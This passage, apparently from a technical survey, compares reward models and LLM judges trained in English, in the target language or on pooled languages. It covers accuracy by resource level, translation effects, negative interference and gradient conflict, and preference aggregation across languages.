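Hong and colleagues removed the difference in quantity. They assembled 86,000 English preference pairs from five datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained one reward model on each version, starting from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, and repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The tests were translations of RewardBench, an English benchmark of preference pairs in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives the average accuracy over the four:

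| Test language | Llama 3B, same-language | Llama 3B, English-trained | Qwen 3B, same-language | Qwen 3B, English-trained | Qwen 7B, same-language | Qwen 7B, English-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 70.7 |

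Training in English raised scores by 4.3 to 6.0 points on Llama and by 2.6 to 4.3 on the smaller Qwen. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the effect was small, from a loss of 0.9 points in Spanish to a gain of 1.1 in Chinese. This suggests that the training language matters less when the base model is stronger, though the evidence comes from only one larger model.

The English-trained reward model had the higher average on Chinese, but it did much worse than the Chinese-trained one on chat. It scored 14.0 points lower on Llama (54.7 against 68.7 percent) and 11.1 points lower on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen (58.7 against 69.8). Its average was still higher because it scored 26.7 and 16.9 points higher on reasoning. Without the reasoning category, the Chinese-trained model averages 2.8 and 1.8 points higher. A developer building a Chinese chatbot should probably care more about the chat score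 than about the average.

Hong and colleagues do not explain the exception, but their full results point to translation as a possible cause. Reward models trained on the Spanish, Italian and Korean versions also beat the English-trained one on Chinese chat with all three base models, though they had no Chinese preference pairs in their training data either. Like the Chinese-trained model, they were trained on machine-translated text. Perhaps this made them less likely to give translated answers low scores for awkward phrasing, as the English-trained model may have done.

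Translation could also account for part of English's lead in reasoning. That category includes mathematics and programming problems in Java, Python and Rust, and a translation system can easily damage formulas or code. If this happened in the training pairs, the four translated versions were worse training data than the English original. The Spanish-trained Llama reward model scored only 81.5 percent on reasoning in the original English benchmark, compared with 95.5 percent for the English-trained one.

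An English-trained reward model can beat one trained in the target language and still judge that language much less accurately than English. The English-trained Llama reward model scored 90.0 percent on the English benchmark but only 79.3 in Spanish and 70.2 in Chinese. The language of the preference data can't fully explain the drop, because the Chinese-trained model also did far better in English (81.0) than in Chinese (65.6). The rest must come from the base model's weaker Chinese, poor translations in the test, or both.

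To test whether more accurate reward models also produced better policies, Hong and colleagues used the reward models to choose DPO pairs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in each language. GPT-4o compared each trained policy's answers to 805 translated prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The English-trained reward model improved the policy in all four languages, with the largest gain, 9.3 points, in Spanish. It produced better policies than the same-language reward models in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and an equally good one in Chinese.

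*Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a similar result for process reward models, which score each step in the solution to a maths problem. Reward models trained in English were better at scoring solutions from two English-centred language models than those trained in the language of the solutions, and a reward model trained on several languages did best overall.

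### When same-language training wins

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, ran a comparison much like Hong and colleagues' and got the opposite result. They translated questions and answers from three Reddit forums, on law, science and simple explanations, into Korean, Thai and Chinese. With Gemma-2b as the base, reward models trained on the translations beat English-trained ones in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language and tied in the ninth. The models trained on translations averaged 65.9 percent accuracy, and the English-trained ones averaged 62.0 percent.

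The results may disagree because the experiments used different kinds of test data. Wu and Choudhury's test pairs came from the same forums as their training pairs and went through the same translation system. A reward model trained on the translations could therefore learn how that system renders a good Reddit answer in Thai, which would help it on the test. Hong and colleagues tested on a separate benchmark, where such knowledge would help less. Gemma-2b is also a small model, and if its Thai or Korean is weak, an English-trained reward model built on it has less knowledge of those languages to draw on.

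Two studies of judges also support training in the target language. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) found that judges trained in the language they evaluated beat those trained in another language for English, Spanish and Basque. In *MENLO*, a judge trained only on English data did worse than the baseline across 47 language varieties.

### Does English training disturb the base model less?

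Hong and colleagues think English-trained reward models do well because English training changes the base model's internal representations least. On this view, a reward model that keeps more of its base model's knowledge of other languages can better apply preferences learned in English to those languages.

To measure the disturbance, they gave a reward model the same passage in five languages and took the vector that its last layer produced for each. They stacked the five vectors as the rows of a matrix and computed its singular values, σ₁ to σ₅, which describe how strongly the vectors extend in each of five independent directions. The measure is the share of the largest:

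σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

The share is 1 if all five vectors point in the same direction, and 0.2 if they have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another. For vectors of equal length, a cosine similarity of 0.8 between every pair gives a share of about 0.53, and 0.95 gives about 0.71. A rise in the share after reward training means the model represents the five versions more similarly than before.

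The English-trained reward models stayed closest to the base model on this measure, and the Korean-trained ones moved furthest towards a single direction. The changes were larger on Llama, where same-language reward models also trailed the English-trained ones by a wider margin.

This is suggestive, but it is a correlation across ten reward models. A better test would be to train on Korean pairs while holding the representations steady and see whether accuracy recovers. The explanation also fits poorly with the results for Chinese chat, where the reward models with more disturbed representations did better.

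Some evidence also suggests that merging languages isn't harmful in itself. Wu and Choudhury's training method, DIAL, merges them on purpose. It adds a second output to the reward model, called a critic, which learns to tell English text from, say, Korean text using the model's internal representations. The rest of the model learns to make the two indistinguishable while also learning preferences from English pairs. The method needs Korean text but no Korean labels. It raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 66.1 percent, about the same as training on translated preference pairs. So if Hong and colleagues are right, the damage must come from losing other information when the representations collapse, which their measure can't distinguish from harmless merging.

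### Does a foreign reward model offer fewer quirks to exploit?

Wu and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on over-optimisation. Suppose good Turkish summaries in the training data happened to contain a certain word unusually often. A Turkish-trained reward model may learn to score that word highly, and selecting or training Turkish answers for high scores will then favour it whether or not it improves the summary. A German-trained reward model has biases too, but they concern German words, which a Turkish policy hardly ever writes, so the language mismatch would protect the policy from the worst of them.

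They tested this by fitting a linear regression to predict a reward model's scores from a bag-of-words representation, which counts the words in a text but ignores their order. R², the share of the variation in scores that the regression accounts for, averaged 0.65 when the reward model scored text in its own language and 0.63 when it scored text in another. The difference is in the predicted direction but very small. Perhaps more striking, word counts predict the scores well in both cases, which suggests that the reward models rely heavily on simple cues.

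The reward models may be relying partly on length, a cue that works in every language. In dialogue, they agreed with a rule based only on length on 72.6 percent of the validation pairs, whereas two unrelated scorers with the same accuracies would agree on 56.6 percent. For Russian dialogue, the length rule was more accurate (71.1 percent) than the Russian-trained reward model (64.4 percent). Some of what transfers between languages may therefore be a preference for longer or shorter answers, which requires no understanding of the text.

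Wu and colleagues also observe that foreign reward models beat the same-language one less often when the judge is the reward model for the target language. They take this to mean that the judge has the same quirks that the same-language policy has exploited. But that policy was optimised for this judge's scores, so it would have an advantage even if the judge had no quirks. They cite the weaker results from translated training data as further evidence, since a reward model trained on Turkish translations would have Turkish quirks, but they acknowledge that translation errors could produce the same result.

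To check for over-optimisation, they plotted win rates against the KL divergence between each policy and its starting model. They found no clear relationship and concluded that they had not observed over-optimisation. This fits poorly with the explanation that same-language policies were exploiting quirks, since one would then expect at least some of them to get worse as they drifted further.

Differences in data quality might account for much of what both explanations are meant to cover. Wu and colleagues had more ratings in English than in any other language, and they suggest that the English annotators may also have been better. Hong and colleagues had equal numbers of preference pairs in each language, but only the English pairs were free of translation errors. Separating these causes would require native preference pairs of similar number and quality in each language, which neither group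 had.

### How far transfer reaches

All the languages in both 2024 comparisons have plenty of text for pretraining. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested two existing reward models, trained on high-resource languages, on Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four Indian languages with much less text. They translated three English preference datasets and corrected the translations by hand. Accuracy averaged 52.7 percent over the 24 combinations of reward model, language and dataset, and 18 of the 24 results were within five points of guessing. In one example, where a user asks how to hotwire a car, the larger reward model scored the safe answer above the unsafe one in English and Hindi but below it in Bodo (−3.64 versus −2.45).

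Ghosal and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy without retraining the reward model. Their method puts labelled examples from related high-resource languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, before the prompt. A separate retrieval model learns which examples best help the reward model distinguish good answers from bad ones. On the safety dataset, this raised the larger reward model's average accuracy from 52 to 68 percent. The method still requires some target-language answers labelled good or bad, but not preference pairs. They measured only accuracy, so we don't know whether the improved scores would train a better policy.

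It is also hard to predict which source language will work for a given target. Wu and colleagues looked for a pattern in their summarisation results and found none:

- The amount of pretraining text did not predict success. Russian was second only to English in mT5's training data, yet the Russian-trained reward model was the worst source under best-of-n.
- Similarity between languages did not either. They compared 123 features of grammar and sound from a standard linguistic database. Four were associated with better transfer at the usual 5 percent threshold, when about six would be by chance, and none remained after correction for the number of tests.
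- The alphabet might matter, since Russian was the only language not written in Latin script. With one such language, there is no way to tell.

Six languages are too few to rule out a moderate effect of any of these factors. A developer therefore has to try several source languages, or start with English because English data are available and English has usually done well.

Finally, translated tests can miss the cases where transfer seems most likely to fail. Hong and colleagues, Wu and Choudhury, and Ghosal and colleagues all translated English questions and kept the English labels. If Korean speakers prefer a more formal answer than Americans do, such a test still counts the American preference as correct, so an English-trained reward model would be marked right when it is wrong for Korean speakers. Wu and colleagues' summaries avoid this problem because people rated them in the original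 language, but summarising a news article leaves less room for cultural differences than giving advice does.

### Taking rewards from an English-trained policy

The English-trained scorer need not be a separate reward model. As the derivation of DPO implies, a policy trained with DPO defines a reward for any answer: β times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become since training began. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, used this reward to carry English preferences into other languages. They started from a version of Llama-3-8B that had gone through DPO on English pairs only, and repeated three steps:

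1. Translate 3,000 English prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French, and have the policy write ten answers to each prompt in each language.
2. Score every answer with the policy's own implicit reward, but pair it with the English version of the prompt, plus an instruction to reply in the target language. Subtract a penalty for length.
3. Take the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a preference pair, and train the policy on these pairs with DPO and an extra term that raises the probability of the preferred answer.

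Using the English prompt is the new part. The implicit reward was learned from English prompts, so keeping the prompt in English leaves only the answer in an unfamiliar language. Yang and colleagues compared this with three alternatives, taking GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 pairs per language as the correct ones:

| Scoring method | Accuracy in English (%) | Average in the other four languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
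| English prompt, original answer | 71 | 65 |
| Prompt in the answer's language | 71 | 56 |
| English prompt, answer translated into English | 71 | 47 |
| Separate reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 65 | 62 |

Scoring translated answers did no better than guessing. Okapi also ranked answers by their English translations, but it used ChatGPT to translate and judge them, whereas Yang and colleagues used the policy itself. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the alternatives because the 100 pairs came from those the new method had constructed, so it had already found a large gap between the answers in each pair. The new method's three-point lead over the separate reward model is also well within the margin of error.

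The effect on the policy is better evidence. One round of training with the new method raised the German win rate by 4.4 points, corrected for answer length, while scoring with German prompts brought almost no gain. After two rounds, the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in the five languages rose from 13.7 to 26.4 percent. Answers also became a third longer, and judges tend to favour long answers. With the correction for length, the win rate rose from 12.3 to 18.2 percent, about half as much. English also improved, although the method used no new English labels.

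Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment with Bengali, Swahili and Thai. The uncorrected win rate doubled in Thai, from 14.2 to 29.6 percent, and tripled in Bengali, from 4.4 to 14.1 percent. In Swahili it rose only from 3.4 to 6.3 percent. The method selects from answers the policy wrote, so if all ten Swahili answers to a prompt are poor, even with a perfect reward it can only pick the least bad one.

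## Accuracy of separate and joint training by resource level

A developer who has preference labels in several languages, or can translate some, can train on each language separately or pool them. Zubiaga and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how the better choice varies with resource level. They trained judges both ways in English, Spanish and Basque, and found that pooling helped in Basque, made little difference in Spanish and hurt in English.

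### Judges in English, Spanish and Basque

Each judge reads a question, an answer, a reference answer and a scoring rubric, then writes an assessment and scores the answer from 1 to 5. The training data were 100,000 English examples from the Feedback Collection, a dataset generated by GPT models. Zubiaga and colleagues used two large language models to translate only the questions and answers into Spanish and Basque, because judges trained with English rubrics had a higher correlation with the reference scores (0.73) than judges trained on full translations (0.56).

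The researchers trained judges from three base models of 8 billion parameters: the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a DeepSeek version of Llama trained on reasoning data, and Latxa, a version with further training in Basque. From each base model, they trained a separate judge for each language and a joint judge on all three languages. They tested the judges on RECON, a set of 500 questions for which GPT-4o wrote answers intended to deserve particular scores, and people checked the results. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the judges' scores and the intended ones, averaged over the three base models. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

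| Test language | Separate judges | Joint judges | Average change | Range of changes across base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.840 | 0.793 | −0.047 | −0.084 to −0.023 |
| Spanish | 0.771 | 0.785 | +0.014 | −0.004 to +0.029 |
| Basque | 0.724 | 0.766 | +0.042 | +0.032 to +0.049 |

Basque scores rose and English scores fell with every base model, which is more convincing than the averages alone. The Spanish difference could easily be due to chance, because the 95 percent confidence interval for a single judge with a correlation of 0.77 on 500 answers runs from about 0.73 to 0.80.

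Having training data in a language mattered more than pooling data across languages. In Basque, the untrained base models had an average accuracy of 0.567. Training on Basque alone added 0.157, and including the other two languages added another 0.042. A developer could also use the English reward model for English and the joint model for every other language, which would require one extra model.

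The joint judges trained on three times as many examples as the separate ones, because their training set contained every example in all three languages. Some of the Basque gain may therefore come from the extra training rather than from the other languages themselves. Zubiaga and colleagues kept the version of each judge with the lowest validation loss, which guards against overtraining but not undertraining. A fairer test would include a Basque-only judge trained for three times as many steps, or a joint judge trained on a third of the examples in each language.

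Parallel data may understate how much pooling can help in practice. The English and Spanish examples here had the same content as the Basque ones, whereas a developer's English data would usually cover questions missing from the Basque set.

These correlations also don't directly measure pairwise accuracy. RECON has one answer per question, so a high correlation shows that a judge can tell good answers to some questions from bad answers to others. In preference training, the judge would have to rank several answers to the same question, often of similar quality, and many would tie because there are only five possible scores.

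Results from one low-resource language, Basque, can't establish a trend. Zubiaga and colleagues call Basque low-resource because open models handle it poorly. Basque also has no known relatives, so a language such as Galician, which is close to Portuguese and Spanish, might gain more from joint training.

### How much depends on the base model

Zubiaga and colleagues also asked whether it is better to translate the training data into Basque or to find a base model that already knows Basque. Latxa trained on English examples reached a correlation of 0.760 on the Basque test, while Llama trained on Basque examples reached 0.717. (Their detailed results, used in the next table, put these at 0.765 and 0.683, which makes the advantage larger.)

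| Base model, tested in Basque | Trained on English | Trained on Basque | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.556 | 0.683 | 0.732 |
| DeepSeek version | 0.586 | 0.728 | 0.760 |
| Latxa | 0.765 | 0.761 | 0.805 |

Compared with Llama trained on Basque, switching the base model to Latxa raises accuracy by 0.078, pooling the languages raises it by 0.049, and doing both raises it by 0.122. The combined gain is almost the sum of the separate gains, so a developer who has made one change can still benefit from the other.

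This suggests a design between separate and joint training, in which a developer trains a reward model for each language on the same pooled data, starting from the base model strongest in that language. This would lose most of the savings from sharing one model. It might also be unnecessary here, since the joint judge built on Latxa was also the best of the three joint judges in English (0.836) and Spanish (0.816).

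### Results outside the training domain

RECON resembles the training data closely, because its makers followed much the same recipe. To see how the judges coped with something less familiar, Zubiaga and colleagues used FLASK, a set of 2,000 examples that people had scored. They machine-translated it into Spanish and Basque. The table gives correlations for judges built on Latxa, with and without joint training:

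| FLASK test language | 8B, untrained | 8B, trained | 70B, untrained | 70B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.301 | 0.393 | 0.594 | 0.440 |
| Spanish | 0.193 | 0.258 | 0.476 | 0.350 |
| Basque | 0.213 | 0.308 | 0.424 | 0.336 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives lower figures for the untrained 70B judge, but it still beats the trained one in all three languages.)

The trained 8B judge had correlations above 0.7 in every language on RECON and below 0.4 on FLASK. Training helped the small judge a little and harmed the large one, which began to give the top score too often. It also became worse at assessing logical correctness, factuality and harmlessness, though slightly better at assessing conciseness and readability. GPT-5.2, without special training, reached 0.684 in English, 0.577 in Spanish and 0.606 in Basque.

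No training strategy was clearly best on FLASK, so the advantage of pooling languages for Basque holds only for data like the training set. That advantage is also much smaller than the loss from changing domain. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more by collecting examples that resemble the policy's own answers than by perfecting the mix of languages.

### Other direct comparisons

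*Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (Doddapaneni, Khan et al., 2024), an earlier paper from the group that made RECON, found the opposite. With equal GPU time, separate judges did better in the low-resource languages than a jointly trained judge or a merged one, which combines the parameters of the separate judges. Each separate judge started from Llama-3.1-8B and was trained on 100,000 translated Feedback Collection examples in one of six languages (Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu).

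The base model family and the source of the training examples were the same as in the Basque experiment, so neither is an obvious reason for the disagreement. The training budget is a more likely reason, because equal GPU time would remove the Basque gain if it came largely from the joint judges' longer training. The number of languages also differs, and nobody has varied it separately from the training budget.

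Doddapaneni and colleagues' separate judges performed fairly evenly across languages. Their agreement with the intended scores, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for agreement by chance), was between 0.74 and 0.75 in five languages and 0.69 in Telugu. The judges were also tested on 100 answers per language that other language models had written and native speakers had scored. Their scores correlated better with the human scores than GPT-4o's did in Bengali, Telugu and Urdu, and worse in Hindi. The questions still came from RECON, so this test changed the domain less than FLASK did.

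Both of these studies trained judges. For scalar reward models, which output a number directly, the closest equivalent is the comparison of process reward models for maths in *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*. The researchers translated two English datasets, with about 850,000 solutions in total, into German, Spanish, French, Russian, Swahili and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model for each of the seven languages and a joint one on all of them, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They then tested best-of-n selection, by average step score, on 64 solutions per problem from each of three language models. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct:

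| Test and solution writer | Seven languages: separate | English-trained | Joint | Swahili: separate | English-trained | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Mistral | 42.5 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| MATH500, Llama | 43.3 | 43.6 | 44.8 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 28.4 |
| MATH500, DeepSeek | 55.1 | 54.9 | 55.6 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 30.6 |
| MGSM, Mistral | 76.0 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 36.0 | 27.2 | 33.2 |
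| MGSM, Llama | 81.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 62.4 | 50.4 | 59.6 |
| MGSM, DeepSeek | 80.5 | 79.0 | 80.5 | 32.0 | 18.4 | 30.0 |

On average, the joint reward model matched or beat the separate ones in all six rows, but never by more than 1.5 points. For Swahili, the low-resource language here, the joint model did slightly better on MATH500, but the Swahili-trained model did better on MGSM by 2.0 to 2.8 points, or five to seven of the test's 250 problems per language. English also gained from joint training on MATH500 and lost on MGSM. These results don't support a general rule that joint training helps low-resource languages and harms English.

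The joint model was more clearly useful in languages with no training data. On MGSM in Japanese, Bengali, Telugu and Thai, it matched the English-trained model when Mistral generated the solutions, and beat it by 3.7 points with Llama and 1.4 with DeepSeek. The researchers also used the joint model to train a policy with PPO, which raised accuracy in Swahili from 33.6 to 41.2 percent but lowered it in Bengali from 45.2 to 40.4. They did not repeat this with separate reward models.

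The maths experiment leaves out differences in taste that might favour separate models, because a correct maths step is correct in every language. Wang and colleagues trained scalar reward models on real human preferences, one on the 13 languages in the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference and one on the English parts. The multilingual model was more accurate on RM-Bench (82.4 against 79.9 percent) and less accurate on JudgeBench (69.4 against 73.7). Both benchmarks are in English, but the multilingual model was trained on no English preference pairs and only a quarter as many samples. It led by 10.8 points on RM-Bench's chat questions and trailed by two or three points on maths and code, which the English parts cover specifically. The comparison shows that preferences can transfer into English, but it didn't test which model would be better in other languages, such as Korean.

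No published experiment appears to have trained scalar reward models by language family and compared them with separate and fully shared ones. The closest evidence gives little reason to expect that family is the right way to group languages. Among the single-language process reward models, the one trained on Russian was best at scoring solutions in French, Swahili, Chinese, Telugu and Thai, none of which is Slavic or written in Cyrillic.

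### Why English-only training lost in Basque

In Zubiaga and colleagues' experiment, English-trained judges averaged 0.636 on the Basque test and 0.663 on the Spanish one, well below the 0.724 and 0.771 of judges trained in those languages. Hong and colleagues had found English-trained reward models more accurate than same-language ones in 11 of 12 comparisons. The two experiments differ in several ways:

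| | Zubiaga and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write an assessment and a score from 1 to 5 | Score the preferred answer in a pair higher |
| Base models | Three versions of Llama 3.1, 8B | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B |
| Training data | 100,000 scored answers per language | About 86,000 preference pairs per language |
| Test data | Made in much the same way as the training data | A separate benchmark |
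| Languages besides English | Spanish, Basque | Spanish, Italian, Korean, Chinese |

Spanish is the only non-English language in both studies, and the conflict there is smaller than it looks because most of the Spanish deficit comes from one base model. English training lowered Llama's correlation in Spanish from 0.669 to 0.447 and raised its mean squared error from 1.54 to 4.13. Always answering 3 would give an error of about 2, because RECON has roughly equal numbers of answers at each score. Something evidently went wrong with this judge, and Zubiaga and colleagues don't explain what.

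With the other two base models, English training gave correlations of 0.766 and 0.775 in Spanish, slightly below the 0.787 that both reached with Spanish training. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the English-trained reward model of similar size (7 billion parameters) also did slightly worse in Spanish than the Spanish-trained one. Without the failed judge, the two experiments' results for Spanish are roughly consistent.

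The base model's knowledge of Basque most likely explains the results in that language. Training in English did much worse than training in Basque with Llama and the DeepSeek version, but just as well with Latxa (0.765 against 0.761), the only base model with special training in Basque.

Results from process reward models support this explanation and show that the problem extends beyond judges that write assessments. On the Swahili portion of MGSM, English-trained models scored 8.8 to 13.6 points lower than Swahili-trained ones. On MATH500, the two did about equally well, perhaps because its problems contain more notation and less everyday language.

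An English-trained reward model built on a newer base model can be useful even in some low-resource languages. *CroCo* used one built on Qwen3-8B to choose DPO pairs in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, and trained a separate policy for each language. It reports that each policy beat its starting model. However, it had no same-language reward models for comparison, and the judges were other language models.

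Other explanations for the conflict remain untested, including the difference between scoring answers and ranking them. Pearson correlation doesn't change when all the scores shift equally, so general leniency towards Basque can't explain the low figures. But leniency that varied from question to question would lower the correlation without affecting the ranking of two answers to the same question. Testing the existing judges on Basque preference pairs would show whether this happened.

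The similarity between training and test data could also have favoured same-language judges, since the same models translated both. Zubiaga and colleagues have some evidence against this. They tested judges on the raw machine translation of RECON and on a version that professional translators had corrected, and found no systematic difference. But a corrected translation still keeps much of the original's wording, so questions written by Basque speakers would be a stronger test.

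No one has repeated Hong and colleagues' experiment in a language that the base model barely knows. Training scalar reward models on English and on Basque preference pairs, starting from both Llama and Latxa, would separate the effect of the task from that of the base model.

### One reward model tested in 23 languages

Much of the other evidence about resource level comes from testing a single reward model in many languages. M-RewardBench is suited to this because it has the same preference pairs in 23 languages. When Gureja and colleagues tested about two dozen reward models on it in 2024, average accuracy ranged from 62.8 percent in Arabic to 68.7 percent in Portuguese. Accuracy was generally higher in languages with more resources and in languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script. Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan languages averaged about 67.5 percent, while Afro-Asiatic and Turkic languages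 averaged about 62.5 percent.

The family averages rest on very few languages. Turkish is the only Turkic language in the benchmark, and Arabic and Hebrew are the only Afro-Asiatic ones. The pattern also breaks down in individual models, as these 2024 accuracies show:

| Language | GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | URM-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | BTRM-Qwen2-7B (scalar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.7 | 79.8 | 75.4 |
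| Chinese | 83.1 | 79.0 | 72.0 |
| Arabic | 83.7 | 76.7 | 70.4 |
| Turkish | 82.9 | 75.5 | 69.9 |
| Persian | 81.9 | 74.2 | 64.4 |
| Hindi | 83.2 | 72.9 | 60.9 |
| Greek | 82.7 | 73.3 | 60.5 |
| Hebrew | 82.4 | 64.0 | 70.3 |

The model built on Qwen2 did worst in Greek, Hindi and Persian, which are all Indo-European, and about as well in Hebrew as on average. The one built on Llama did worst in Hebrew by a wide margin. If language family or script determined accuracy, the two models would have done worst in the same languages. Differences in what their base models learned seem a better explanation, though the two were also trained on different preference data.

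Translation quality also accounts for part of the variation. Translating the benchmark with Google Translate instead of NLLB, a weaker system, raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points, which is up to half of the gap between Arabic and Portuguese. Translation systems are usually worse in languages with less text.

On average, judges scored about 3 points lower in the other languages than in English, and scalar reward models scored more than 8 points lower. The Llama-based scalar model dropped 20.8 points on chat but only 3.4 on safety.

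Accuracy has risen a good deal since then. The next table sets two of the 2024 results beside two that *CroCo* published in May 2026. It splits the average into six western European languages (German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese) and the rest:

| Model | Tested | All languages | Six western European | The rest, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 2024 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 75.3 |
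| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 2024 | 83.5 | 84.6 | 83.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 2026 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (judge) | 2026 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 90.6 |

The newer scalar model is 12 points more accurate than the older one, but the gap between the two groups of languages is still a little over 3 points. That gap shrank from 1.5 points with one judge to less than 1 with the other. Accuracy has little room left to improve, since native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with the benchmark's corrected labels 94 to 98 percent of the time.

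Much of this progress comes from better base models. The Skywork model was trained on English preference data, and its base, Qwen3-8B, already scored 86.6 percent in the *mR3* experiments before any training as a judge. Training methods can improve accuracy further. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mR3's data with a method meant to keep judges from reacting to signs of translation. On M-RewardBench, the resulting judge beat both a counterpart built on the same base model and a much larger multilingual judge.

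Even an accurate reward model may give higher scores in some languages than in others for equally good answers. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compares four judges and four scalar reward models on M-RewardBench's parallel answers and reports a bias towards higher scores in lower-resource languages. The bias may be small among well-supported languages. When the Skywork model scored EuroLLM-9B's answers in seven European languages for *CroCo*, the average scores differed by at most 0.9 points, while scores within each language had a standard deviation of about 6.

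A gap in accuracy between languages does not necessarily come from sharing one reward model, and separate models may not close it. A separate model built on the same base would have the same weakness in Hebrew, and the test would contain the same translation errors. All 12 of Hong and colleagues' same-language reward models were more accurate in English than in the language they were trained on, by 5.9 to 15.4 points.

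The correlations for Zubiaga and colleagues' separately trained judges differed by 0.116 between English and Basque. Joint training narrowed this gap to 0.027, but more than half of the narrowing came from worse results in English, so a smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement.

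## When training on several languages together lowers accuracy

In Zubiaga and colleagues' experiment, English judges became less accurate when their training data also included Spanish and Basque. English performance also fell under DPO in Cohere's Aya experiments. Such losses, called negative interference, are the main technical reason to consider a separate reward model for each language. Researchers usually attribute them to limited model capacity and conflicting gradients. But joint training often changes other things, such as the amount of data per language or the people who labelled it, which can also lower accuracy.

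### Limited capacity and conflicting gradients

A model's capacity is how much it can learn with its parameters. If a high value of some shared parameter would work best for English and a low one for Basque, a small model may have to use a value in between. A larger model may have other parameters that can compensate.

Gradients show this competition during training. The gradient of the loss in language k, written gₖ, has one entry per parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to a weighted sum of the gradients, d = Σₖ wₖgₖ, and the learning rate η sets the size of the move. For a small step, the loss in language j changes by about

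ΔLⱼ ≈ −η(gⱼ · d)

The dot product gⱼ · d multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The loss falls if the dot product is positive and rises if it is negative.

Gradient cosine similarity compares the directions of two gradients:

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

|g| is the length of the gradient. The similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Two languages conflict when the similarity is negative, because a training step on either language alone would raise the other's loss.

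Suppose a model has two parameters, with an English gradient of (3, 1) and a Basque gradient of (−1, 2). The dot product is −1 and the cosine similarity is about −0.14, so the languages conflict slightly. The effect of a joint step depends on the weights:

| English weight | Basque weight | Joint gradient d | Change in English loss | Change in Basque loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | (2.6, 1.1) | −8.9η | +0.4η |
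| 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, 1.5) | −4.5η | −2η |

The joint step raises the Basque loss when English has nine times as much weight as Basque. With equal weights, it lowers both losses, although the gradients conflict just as much. Any English weight between 1/11 and 5/6 would help both languages here. So if a low-resource language gets worse under joint training, a developer can try giving it more weight before training a separate model.

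PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients) keeps the language weights the same and changes the gradients. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that points against the other. In the example, the English gradient becomes (2.8, 1.4) and the Basque one becomes (−0.7, 2.1). With the 9 to 1 weights, the joint step then lowers the Basque loss by 0.49η instead of raising it by 0.4η, and it still lowers the English loss by 8.82η.

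A conflict between two languages' gradients at one training step may disappear later, so its timing matters. Joint training settles where the weighted gradients add up to zero. If both gradients are zero there, no small change can improve either language. The trade-off is lasting only if the gradients instead point in exactly opposite directions, so that any further gain in one language makes the other worse.

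### Different preferences in different languages

Speakers of two languages may also prefer different answers. Suppose 80 percent of raters in one language prefer a formal answer to an informal one, but only 40 percent do in another. A reward model that couldn't tell the languages apart, trained on equal amounts of data from each, would learn that about 60 percent of raters prefer the formal answer. It would then score that answer higher in both languages, even though most raters in the second prefer the informal one.

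*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a general version of this result. When a model lacks information about something that affects raters' choices, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that raters prefer an answer to the alternatives. With two answers and equal data, that average is the 60 percent above. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that with more answers, the Borda count favours a compromise that no group strongly dislikes over an answer that a narrow majority prefers. A reward model without information about language would therefore tend to favour answers that are acceptable to raters in every language, even if no group likes them best.

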